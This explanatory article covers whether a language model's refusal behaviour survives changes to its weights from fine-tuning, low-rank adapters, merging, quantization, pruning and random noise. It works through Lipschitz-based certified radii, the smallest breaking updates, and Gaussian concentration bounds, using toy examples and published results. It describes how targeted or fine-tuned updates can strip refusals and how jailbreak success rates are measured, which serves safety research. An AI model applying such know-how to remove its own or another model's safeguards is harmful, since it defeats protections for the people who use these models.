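# Whether the safety behaviour of trained models survives changes to their weights: guarantees and evidence

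## What it means for safety behaviour to survive a change of weights

A trained AI model is, in practice, a long list of numbers called weights or parameters, which set the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the network behaves as its developers want. The developers then test the model for safety at one setting of the weights, but many people run it at a different setting because someone has since trained it further, compressed it or rounded its weights to save memory. Experiments can show whether the tested safety behaviour survived a particular change. Under some conditions, a mathematical proof can show that it survives a whole range of changes that nobody has tried.

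Let θ be the list of all a model's weights and d the number of weights, which may be seven or eight billion for a model that runs on a single graphics card. An update, Δθ, is the list of d numbers given by the weights after a change minus the weights before it. Its size is usually measured by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An update that adds 0.3 to one weight and 0.4 to another has a Euclidean norm of 0.5. Another common norm is the largest change to any single weight, which is 0.4 in this example.

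### From weights to refusals

A language model takes a text and computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The software then either draws a token at random from those probabilities or takes the one with the highest logit (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and repeats. The margin is the chosen token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. A small change to the weights moves every logit a little. Under greedy decoding, the reply stays the same as long as every margin stays above zero. If one token changes, the rest of the reply may change too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

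Refusal of harmful requests comes mostly from post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the stage in which developers refine a base model already trained on enormous amounts of text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out one common recipe, which mixes ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals. Training then minimises the sum of −log π(y_t | x, y_<t) over the tokens of each target answer, where π is the probability that the model gives to token y_t after the prompt x and the earlier tokens. Refusals need to make up only about 5% of the data to produce safe answers on roughly 95% of toxic prompts. This loss depends only on the model's behaviour at its present weights, so it does not reward refusals that would persist if the weights changed.

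*SafeStart* (2026) cites several findings that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply, so the margins at those positions matter a lot. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from refusal training towards the approach of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which focuses on whether the output is safe and allows partial answers. Studies of weight changes, however, still mostly count refusals.

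To measure safety behaviour, researchers run the model on a set of test prompts, and a judge, often another language model, marks each answer as safe (1) or unsafe (0). The average is the safety score. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats this score as a function of the weights, which the mathematical analysis requires. Security researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts built to get around refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

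Such figures are less reliable than they look. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies count one attempt per prompt, while others count a success if any of several hundred attempts works. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The judge that decides whether a model complied also makes mistakes. In their example, two systems each comply with half of the harmful requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts compliance for one system and undercounts it for the other. This matters particularly for altered weights, because an update that changes a model's style, or makes it ramble, can change the judge's error rate along with the behaviour under test. Matching phrases such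 as "I am sorry" does not solve the problem, at least for reasoning models, where *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found it less reliable.

### How weights change after testing

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it can change every weight. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter instead keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition ΔW, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. An engineer can run the adapter alongside the original model or merge it permanently by replacing W with W + ΔW. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this works only if they all come from the same base model.

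Compression also changes weights, though nobody intends it to change behaviour. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization rounds them to a coarse grid, often with sixteen levels (4 bits). These changes accumulate. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a widespread method that trains adapters on top of a frozen 4-bit model, and *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports a relative rounding error of 0.1–0.3% for each round of unpacking, merging and rounding again. Memory faults and analogue chips can also alter stored values. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a fault hits a stored number, so the error appears everywhere the network reuses it.

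People often download models whose weights have been changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. Among the most popular models, quantized ones made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% a year earlier. Adapters and similar light fine-tuning accounted for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 descendants of one IBM language model over five generations. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may adopt such derivatives without repeating the original safety work.

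Fine-tuning on specialised data often lowers the refusal rate, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes. Reports on compression conflict. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes small models that lose refusals after 4-bit quantization or after pruning of 10–20% of their weights, while the earlier work that *SafeStart* cites found that weight quantization had little effect on safety for most models.

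### Random, worst-case and trained updates

Length alone is a poor guide to how much damage an update will do, because direction matters too. Random noise that adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every weight is an update with no preferred direction. Its length is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. With seven billion weights and σ = 0.003, the length is roughly 250, but the noise typically moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any single direction fixed in advance.

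A worst-case update of the same length puts all 250 units into the most damaging direction. Trained updates are neither random nor worst-case. Gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the new data, and that direction may or may not interfere with refusal. When Chen and colleagues rescaled updates to a common length, the harm from fine-tuning ranged from about that of random noise to far more, depending on the data.

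Rounding the weights (quantization) fits none of the three descriptions neatly. The rounding errors are a fixed function of the weights, even though they look random, so a theorem about Gaussian noise does not automatically cover a quantized model.

### Three kinds of guarantee in a model with two weights

Take a model with just two weights, θ = (2, 1), that can either refuse or comply. A harmful prompt reaches it as the pair of numbers x = (0.6, 0.8), and the refusal logit exceeds the compliance logit by the margin

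m = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Under greedy decoding the model refuses as long as m is positive.

The strictest guarantee covers every update in a set. An update (a, b) changes the margin by 0.6a + 0.8b. Since x has length 1, the size of that change can never exceed the length of the update. Every update shorter than 2 therefore leaves the refusal in place, and 2 is the certified radius. The radius cannot be larger, because the update (−1.2, −1.6) has length exactly 2 and brings the margin to zero. In a deep network, the radius that can be proved safe is usually smaller than the shortest breaking update that attacks find, and the true limit lies between these two lengths. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) addresses this gap by studying the smallest breaking update.

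A weaker guarantee holds with high probability over random noise. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to both weights makes the margin vary around 2 with standard deviation 1, so it stays positive with probability 0.977. About 13.5% of the noise draws are longer than 2, which puts them outside the certified radius, but most of those point in directions that leave the margin positive. This guarantee describes random draws and doesn't ensure that any particular update is safe, so someone who deliberately picks (−1.3, −1.7) will break the refusal every time.

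The remaining kind of guarantee concerns the average of many noisy copies. A smoothed model adds fresh noise to its weights before each answer. With σ = 1, it refuses the prompt 97.7% of the time. An update of length 1, even one chosen to do the most damage, can reduce the average margin to 1 and the refusal rate to 84.1% at worst. An update of length 2 can reduce the refusal rate to 50%. The guarantee therefore covers deliberate and trained updates, and it weakens gradually as updates get longer, whereas the strict certificate guarantees nothing beyond a certain length. But it applies only to the smoothed model, which already fails 2.3% of the time before any update, and not to the ordinary model with fixed weights.

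### Probability over noise, prompts and sampling

"The model refuses with 95% probability" can mean at least three things, and the toy model can produce a different number for each.

With noise added to the weights, the probability of refusal was 97.7%. If we make a hundred noisy copies and then hold their weights fixed, about 98 will refuse this prompt every time and two will comply every time. If we instead remove the noise and let the original model sample its answer rather than take the top score, the softmax at a margin of 2 gives refusal a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%. This single unaltered model complies about once in every eight tries, and a user who asks ten times will get at least one harmful answer with probability 0.72. In a third case, the original model uses greedy decoding and the prompts vary. Suppose that one harmful prompt in twenty arrives as (−0.6, 0.8), where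 the margin is −0.4 and the model complies. The safety score is 95%, but the model always fails on the same prompts, and an attacker who finds them will succeed every time.

Published figures differ in the same way. OpenAI's estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy refers to a distribution of real conversations, with the weights fixed. Chen and colleagues held the prompts fixed and varied the noise. For the seven-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score intact at σ = 0.01. The 90% is a share of possible noise directions, and the 99% allows for their having tested only a limited number of them. The multi-turn jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses repeated sampling, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n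 attempts.

### What a certificate must specify

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every update in a stated set, or with a stated probability. The property has to be definite, such as a positive margin or a safety score above 0.9 under a named judge, because "robust to small weight changes" is too vague to prove. The certificate also has to specify the inputs it covers, because proofs for one prompt, for a fixed list of 500 prompts and for every possible prompt differ greatly in strength.

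The set of updates is defined using a norm, and the choice of norm can greatly change the apparent size of an update. If rounding moves each of seven billion weights by 0.001, the update has size 0.001 when measured by its largest single change, but about 84 when measured by Euclidean length. The two-weight model has a radius of 2 in Euclidean length, but only 1.43 if each weight may move independently by up to that amount. Some proofs count changes to some parameters more than others. For a specially constructed network, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) bounds the change in output by a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the weights, in which a change to a hidden unit's input weight counts twice as much as one to the output bias. The bound is deterministic and holds for every input with coordinates between 0 and 1 and for all weights between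 −2 and 2.

When a certificate involves probability, it has to specify the confidence level and what is random. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected error to stay below a threshold at every point of a region of weights. That expectation can be estimated only from N sampled examples, so the paper adds a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), for an error between 0 and 1 and a failure probability β. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.01, the margin is about 0.048, so a developer who wants to certify an error of at most 10% must show at most 5.2% on the sample, at the worst weights in the region. The 1% accounts only for the risk of an unrepresentative sample, because the proof already covers every update inside the region.

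## Bounding the effect of any small weight change with a Lipschitz constant

In the two-weight model, no update could move the margin by more than the update's own length, which is why a margin of 2 gave a certified radius of 2. A deep network has no such obvious limit, but the same argument works for any model if we know how fast its output can change as its weights change. That number is a Lipschitz constant. Fix the input, and let h(θ) be the list of logits that the model computes with weights θ. The logits are L-Lipschitz in the weights if

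‖h(θ + Δθ) − h(θ)‖ ≤ L ‖Δθ‖

for every θ and every update Δθ, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. A certificate needs a little less than this: the inequality has to hold from the current weights, for all updates up to the radius in question.

### From the constant to a certified radius

Suppose the model chooses token t with margin m, and an update lets a rival token r overtake it. Before the update, the logit of t was ahead by at least m, so the two logit changes must satisfy Δh_r − Δh_t ≥ m. The difference between two numbers a and b is never more than √2 times √(a² + b²), and it reaches that value when they are equal and opposite. The changes to these two logits are only part of the full list of logit changes, whose length is at most L‖Δθ‖. Therefore

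m ≤ √2 L ‖Δθ‖, or ‖Δθ‖ ≥ m / (√2 L).

Any update shorter than this does not change the decision. Evans and Tanner's *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* proves this result for a family of norms. The factor is √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 if we measure both weights and logits by their largest single change.

Researchers have long applied the same reasoning to changes in a model's input. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that once L is known, such a certificate takes only one run of the model, which gives the margin. They also warn that the certificate proves a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a model complies with a harmful request by a wide margin, the theorem also gives that compliance a large certified radius.

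The factor √2 allows for both logits moving, so the certified radius can be smaller than the true one. If the compliance logit in the two-weight model is fixed at zero, then L = 1 and the theorem certifies a radius of 1.41, although the true radius is 2. Bounding the change in the margin directly certifies the full radius of 2.

### One linear layer

Most networks end by multiplying a vector z, computed by the earlier layers, by a matrix W to give the logits. An update ΔW to this matrix changes the logits by ΔW z. The length of that change is at most ‖ΔW‖‖z‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the update's Euclidean norm, and it equals this bound when every row of ΔW is a multiple of z. The Lipschitz constant L of the logits with respect to W is therefore ‖z‖.

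In this case the theorem is exact. The smallest weight change that closes a margin m adds m z/(2‖z‖²) to the rival token's row and subtracts the same vector from the chosen token's row. Each row changes by m/(2‖z‖), so the combined change has length m/(√2‖z‖), which is the certified radius.

Even an exact worst-case bound can be uninformative about ordinary changes. For example, if a language model's z has 4,096 entries, each equal to 1 or −1, its length is 64, and a margin of 5 gives a certified radius of 5/(√2 × 64), or about 0.055. If the model has 32,000 possible tokens, W has about 131 million entries, and rounding each of them by 0.001 produces an update of length 11.4, about 200 times the certified radius. But if the rounding errors have random signs, they typically change the margin of 5 by only about 0.09.

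Limiting each weight separately matches rounding better. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, let every entry of a matrix move by up to ε. For the last layer, they show that the margin then changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute entries of z. In the example, this certifies every update that moves each entry by less than 0.0006. If all 131 million entries move by that much, the update has length 7, far beyond the Euclidean radius. Each certificate covers some updates that the other does not.

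### How layer norms multiply in a deep network

An update to an early layer changes that layer's output, and each later layer may amplify the change. The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so it is the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by W. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general rule that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants.

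Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound on weight changes. They took a network of D layers with ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Let the input have length at most B, and let layer i change from W_i to W_i + U_i, with ‖U_i‖₂ no more than 1/D of ‖W_i‖₂. Then the output changes by at most

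e × B × (‖W_1‖₂ × … × ‖W_D‖₂) × (‖U_1‖₂/‖W_1‖₂ + … + ‖U_D‖₂/‖W_D‖₂),

where e is about 2.718.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. At layer i + 1, the altered matrix stretches the existing error by a factor of at most ‖W_{i+1}‖₂ + ‖U_{i+1}‖₂. The alteration also acts on the original signal, which adds a new error of at most ‖U_{i+1}‖₂ times that signal's length. ReLU doesn't increase the error, because it never increases the distance between two vectors. The norm of each U is at most 1/D of the norm of its layer's W, so the alterations raise the bound on the old error by at most a factor of 1 + 1/D per layer, which is a factor of less than e over D layers.

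For a ten-layer network in which every spectral norm is 1 and every layer changes by 1%, the bound is 0.27B. If every spectral norm is 2, the bound is 1,024 times larger, or about 278B. It would be just as useful if the margins also grew 1,024-fold, but they usually don't, because a signal seldom lines up with the direction that each layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the spectral norms is 100, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. For this reason, Brau and colleagues call estimates made by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants overly pessimistic.

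The lemma depends only on the relative change in each layer, so multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the bound unchanged, although it alters the Euclidean length of a given relative change. Neyshabur and colleagues used the lemma to explain why trained networks work on new data, and they acknowledge that numerical methods give much tighter results for that purpose.

Tsai and colleagues prove bounds with a similar structure for deeper changes. If every weight in one layer moves by up to ε, each unit in that layer changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. Each later layer multiplies this error by at most the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its units. When several layers change at once, the proof adds their contributions and computes each layer's inputs as if the weights in earlier layers had already moved by the maximum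 allowed amount.

These sums can be much larger than spectral norms. A unit with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.03 has an absolute sum of 30, while a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of such weights with random signs has a spectral norm of only about 1.9. Over ten layers, multiplying by 30 instead of 1.9 gives a result about 10¹² times larger. Tsai and colleagues accept that only small changes are manageable, because the error grows quickly from layer to layer. Their main tests used a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits.

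*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had earlier computed a certified region of weights for a given network and linked it to quantization. Its procedure needs more computation than a closed formula and is closer to the interval methods that come later.

### The smallest change that alters one layer's effect

A lower bound on the length of a breaking update doesn't show how much longer the shortest one is. For changes to a single layer, Evans and Tanner find the shortest length exactly under certain conditions. Suppose the layer receives the vector z, and shifting its output by δ would give the logits a chosen new value. The update must satisfy ΔW z = δ, so its length is at least ‖δ‖/‖z‖. The matrix δzᵀ/‖z‖² satisfies this equation and has exactly that length. A layer is therefore easier to subvert when z is large or the required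 shift δ is small. The rows of this shortest update are all multiples of z, so it has rank one, and even a rank-one adapter could implement it.

Finding δ requires running the later layers backwards from the new logits, so those layers must be invertible near the current point. ReLU violates this condition wherever it sets a negative input to zero. The resulting δ is also the minimum only for one specified set of new logits, and a smaller change may produce some other wrong answer.

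Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network with invertible activations that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They trained one layer at a time to flip a decision while penalising the length of the change. For the fourth layer, the formula gives 0.104 as the minimum length needed to flip the decision, and the trained change flipped it at 0.110. For the fifth, the figures were 0.105 and 0.112. With a stronger penalty, the changes stayed below the minimum and no decision flipped.

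In a ten-layer network without activations, they compared the changes found by training with the Lipschitz bound for each layer. They computed this bound by multiplying the later matrices together before taking the norm and using the actual length of the incoming signal. Both steps make the bound tighter than one based on the product of layer norms. The bound held throughout and was much closer to the observed changes than its worst-case growth with depth would suggest.

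However, single-layer minimums don't certify a fine-tuned model. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing more layers to change can never increase the length of the weight change needed, and in their experiment this length fell as they let more layers change. A safe radius for the whole model may therefore be smaller than the safe radius of its most sensitive layer.

### A slope measured at one point

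Evans and Tanner ran a larger test on ResNet18, an image classifier with about eleven million weights. They had prepared it so that pruning would change its answer. On one image the margin was 2.55. They estimated L at about 564, which gives a radius of 2.55/(√2 × 564), or 0.0032. An update of that length moves each weight by about one millionth on average.

| Share of weights pruned | Length of the update | Margin change allowed by the estimate, √2 L‖Δθ‖ | Margin after pruning |
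|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The decision survived an update 23 times longer than the estimated radius and failed at one 29 times longer. The true safe radius could still be less than 23 times the estimate, because pruning moves the weights in only one direction, and an update aimed at the most sensitive direction might change the decision at a length far below 0.09. At 16% pruning, the margin had fallen by 1.32, while the estimate allowed a fall of almost 58, which suggests that the margin was fairly insensitive to pruning for most of the distance.

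The radius of 0.0032 is also not yet a certificate, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the Jacobian at the current weights. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every weight, and its largest singular value is the fastest rate at which the logits can change for tiny updates from those weights. The slopes may become steeper as the weights move, so to cover a ball of updates, L must be at least as large as the fastest rate at every point in the ball.

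A tiny network shows how far off the one-point estimate can be. Let one hidden unit have an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and let the margin for refusing be 1 − ab. At a = b = 0.1, the margin is 0.99 and its slope has length 0.141, so the one-point estimate gives a safe radius of 0.99/0.141, or about 7. This is more than five times too large, because the shortest update that brings the margin to zero moves both weights to 1 and has length 1.27. A valid radius can be found by bounding the slope. The slope at (a, b) has the same length as the vector (a, b), so within distance r of the starting point it is at most 0.141 + r. The margin therefore stays positive if r(0.141 + r) < 0.99, which certifies a radius of about 0.93, below the true limit of 1.27.

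The estimates of L in the ResNet18 experiment vary by less than 0.3% between rows. Evans and Tanner attribute the variation to the random starting direction of their estimation method, so the figures are not evidence that the slope stays constant as the weights move. If only one layer changes and no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the ball, the logits are exactly linear in that layer's weights, and the slope measured at one point is valid throughout the ball. Relying on this requires a proof that no ReLU switches.

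Evans and Tanner applied the same tools to Phi-2, a small language model, by replacing matrices of rank 2,560 with lower-rank approximations. On their examples, the Lipschitz estimate predicted unchanged outputs down to about rank 2,100. A linearised version of the exact formula, which replaces the later layers with their slopes, predicted unchanged outputs down to about rank 1,900. Evans and Tanner describe this version as a tool for studying sensitivity, not as a formal certificate.

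### Attention and the constants of transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers, which combine layers like those above with attention. For each position in the text, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The weights in this average come from a softmax over dot products, so they depend on the vectors being averaged.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention, unlike ordinary layers, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose every position holds a single number. One position holds u, the others hold x_1, x_2 and so on, and the averaging weights are proportional to e^(a u x_j), where a comes from the layer's trained weights. The output is the weighted average of the x_j, and its slope with respect to u is a times their weighted variance. At u = 0 the average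 is uniform. If half the other positions hold 10 and half hold −10, the variance is 100, and if they hold 1,000 and −1,000, it is a million. Because larger inputs can make the variance arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

That theorem concerns changes to the inputs, whereas a weight certificate keeps the prompt fixed. In the single-number example, the slope with respect to a is u times the same variance, which is finite if the numbers are finite. Attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to its own weights for a given prompt. But an update to the layers below changes the vectors that enter attention, so the theorem becomes relevant again.

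*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that inputs are bounded in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite, and cites a bound for inputs inside a ball of a given radius. A certificate still needs a numerical value for that radius at every layer, for every update in the set.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, calculated Lipschitz bounds for whole transformers. They rescaled attention, removed the normalisation layers and capped the size of every weight matrix during training. They then bounded the size of the signals in the network and used this to bound how much each block could amplify a change. Their largest model had 145 million weights and learned to predict the next token of internet text. With the bound held at 10, it predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly. Matching an unconstrained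 model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

These constants are for changes to the input, but they matter for weights because a change to an early layer changes the input to every later layer. Newhouse and colleagues say in general terms that the constant for the weights of the lower part of a network depends on the input constant of the upper part. If the only available bound for the upper part is around 10²⁶⁴, the certified radius in the lower weights is roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴ for an ordinary margin. Storing the weights in any usual format already changes them by far more than that.

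The true constant may be far smaller than the bound. In the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest signal that Newhouse and colleagues observed over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. They conclude that the constrained model operates far from the worst case. A smaller transformer, with three layers and trained on Shakespeare, predicted about 60% of its much simpler text correctly with a bound below 2. So far, only models of that size have combined a useful bound with competitive accuracy.

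### When very wide networks are nearly linear

If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, the slope would be the same everywhere. An estimate of L from one point would then be a proven bound, and we could calculate the smallest update that breaks the safety behaviour from the slopes. Very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights under particular conditions.

The network with margin 1 − ab shows why width helps. A wider version has n hidden units instead of one, and its compliance logit is (a_1b_1 + … + a_nb_n)/√n. If every weight is 1 or −1, the gradient of this logit with respect to the weights has length √2 at any width. Moving the weights a distance r changes the gradient by a vector of length exactly r/√n, so with 10,000 units, an update of length 1 changes the gradient by only 0.01.

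This is enough for a real certificate. If the refusal logit is fixed so that the margin is 1, the one-point estimate gives a radius of 1/√2, or 0.7071. Allowing for the steepest slope within the ball requires r(√2 + r/100) < 1, which gives a radius of 0.7036. The correction that made a large difference with one hidden unit now reduces the radius by about half of one percent.

The result depends on the factor 1/√n, which keeps each unit's contribution small, and on updates whose norm is small compared with √n. It holds for smooth activations, but ReLU needs a separate argument about how many units switch on or off. In deep networks, the correction also includes factors that grow with depth, and a narrow layer in the middle can make the result fail. Researchers call this setting the neural tangent kernel regime. The standard theory starts from random weights and lets the width grow without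 limit.

A finished language model has a fixed width, and training has moved its weights far from their random starting values. Its developers would have to bound the curvature around the trained weights before relying on near-linearity. Even then, linearity makes L easier to compute but doesn't make it small, so a perfectly linear model could still have a tiny certified radius.

### From one token to a long answer

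All these bounds apply to the choice of a single token, but an answer may contain hundreds. Suppose an update changes every logit by at most η at each step. The Euclidean bound guarantees this if L‖Δθ‖ ≤ η for every text the model has to continue while generating the answer.

A margin can shrink by at most 2η, so under greedy decoding the whole answer stays the same if every margin along it exceeds 2η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 at every step, however long the answer is. In a 500-token answer, the guarantee no longer holds if even one margin is 0.02 or less.

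If the model samples its answers, the bound gets weaker with length. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Each of these two terms moves by at most η, so the token's probability grows by a factor of at most e^(2η). The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and for a given answer of T tokens it grows by at most

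e^(2ηT).

With η = 0.01 and T = 500, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of a harmful answer could then rise from one in a billion to about one in 45,000. If the probability began at one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. Keeping the growth below a factor of two over 500 tokens would require η to be below 0.0007.

The same factor applies to the total probability of any set of harmful answers of at most T tokens, provided the limit on η holds at every step of each answer. Some failures have a better bound, because an answer cannot be more probable than its opening and safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. If a harmful answer has to begin with one of a known set of five-token openings, the total probability of those openings grows by at most a factor of e^0.1, an increase of about 11%. This bound is of little use for a model that begins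 harmlessly and complies later.

An update that raises the probability of one particular answer at all 500 steps can approach the full factor, and fine-tuning on that answer pushes in this direction. There is no reason to expect random noise to favour the same answer at every step. If noise moved the log-probability of each token up or down by 0.02, independently at each step, the log-probability of the whole answer would typically change by about 0.45, compared with 10 in the worst case.

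## Concentration of measure under random weight noise

In the earlier one-layer example, errors with random signs moved the margin far less than a worst-case update of the same length would. That calculation depended on the layer being linear, but the Gaussian concentration inequality gives a similar result for any function with a finite Lipschitz constant.

### The inequality

Let f be a number that depends on the weights, such as the margin on one prompt, and suppose that an update Δθ never changes f by more than L‖Δθ‖. Let ε be random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, and let μ be the average of f(θ + ε) over all noise draws. Then, for every t > 0,

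P( f(θ + ε) ≤ μ − t ) ≤ exp( −t² / (2L²σ²) ).

The inequality does not depend on the number of weights, d. It bounds the probability that f falls more than Lσ√(2 ln(1/δ)) below its mean by δ. For example, f falls more than about 3.0Lσ below its mean in at most 1% of draws, and more than about 5.3Lσ below it in at most one draw in a million. The Lipschitz constant alone would allow f to change by Lσ√d, because a typical draw has length σ√d.

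*Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2016), a textbook chapter by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, credits the result to Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov, who proved it in 1976. If f is linear with slope L, then f(θ + ε) is exactly Gaussian with standard deviation Lσ. The inequality therefore means, roughly, that no L-Lipschitz function spreads out more than a linear function with slope L.

### Why the number of weights drops out

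Tel Aviv University's *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (2005) gives a short argument for a weaker version. When L = 1 and σ = 1, two independent noise vectors x and y are about √(2d) apart, so f could in principle differ between them by that much. The arc x cos α + y sin α, with α running from 0 to π/2, connects x to y. At every point of the arc, the position and the velocity are independent Gaussian vectors.

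The rate at which f changes is the dot product of its gradient with the velocity. The gradient depends only on the position and has length at most 1. The velocity has length about √d, but it is random and independent of the gradient, so at any given position the dot product is Gaussian with standard deviation at most 1. Its average absolute value is at most √(2/π), or 0.80. Over the whole arc, f therefore changes by at most √(π/2), or 1.25, on average, for any d.

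The exponential bound is harder to prove. *Entropy and Concentration*, a set of lecture notes by Tropp, starts from the entropy of a positive random quantity Y, defined as E[Y ln Y] − E[Y] ln E[Y], where E is the average. For a function f with L = 1 and any number s, the Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality bounds the entropy of e^(sf) by (s²/2) E[e^(sf)]. The proof treats one coordinate at a time and adds the squared slopes. Their sum is the squared length of the gradient, which is at most 1 for any number of coordinates.

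Herbst's argument turns this into E[e^(s(f−μ))] ≤ e^(s²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that f exceeds μ by at least t is at most e^(s²/2 − st), and choosing s = t gives e^(−t²/2). Applying the same argument to −f gives the same bound on the probability that f falls below μ by at least t.

### The noise that ResNet18 could tolerate

The image classifier ResNet18 from *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* had a margin of 2.55 on one image and an estimated Lipschitz constant of 564 for its logits. The constant for the margin is √2 times larger, or about 798. For a failure probability of one in a million, the inequality requires

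σ ≤ 2.55 / (798 × 5.26) = 0.0006.

With eleven million weights, noise of this size has a norm of about 2.0, roughly 630 times the worst-case radius of 0.0032 that follows from the same two numbers. The ratio is √(d / (2 ln(1/δ))), so it doesn't depend on the margin or on L. For a model with seven billion weights, it would be about 16,000.

The calculation assumes that the constant of 798 holds everywhere and that the mean margin under noise is still 2.55. Neither is established, because Evans and Tanner estimated the constant at only one point and measured the margin without noise. Their pruning results are compatible with the constant. Between 16% and 17% pruning, the margin fell by 4.06 while the weights moved about 0.056, an average slope of 73, which is below 798. But pruning had moved the weights by only 0.09 when the decision changed, whereas the noise moves them by 2.0.

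### The mean margin can fall

Concentration keeps the margin near its mean, but the mean may be far below the margin at the trained weights. For example, a function that equals 2.55 at the trained weights and falls by 798 per unit of distance in every direction satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly. Under the noise above, its mean is about −1,600, and nearly every draw gives a value within 2 of that mean.

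A less extreme version of this example is plausible because training moves the weights towards values where the margin is high. For small noise, the mean changes by about σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each of the d weights. By this approximation, an average second derivative of −1.25 would remove the whole margin in the ResNet18 example. Each weight would lower the mean by only about two ten-millionths, but the network has eleven million weights. The number of weights therefore does not affect the spread but can affect the mean, which developers have to estimate by sampling.

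### Bounding the slope wherever the noise goes

A network with more than one layer usually has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all weights. For example, the slope of the two-weight margin 1 − ab grows without limit as a and b grow. Gaussian noise can move the weights to any point, however unlikely, so the theorem does not apply directly.

The standard remedy is to bound the slope only inside a ball of radius σ(√d + s). The length of the noise is itself a Lipschitz function of the noise, with mean at most σ√d, so a draw falls outside the ball with probability at most exp(−s²/2). Replacing any such draw with the nearest point on the ball's surface gives a new function with the same Lipschitz constant everywhere. The theorem then holds with the mean of the new function in place of the original mean, and the probability of leaving the ball is added to the failure probability.

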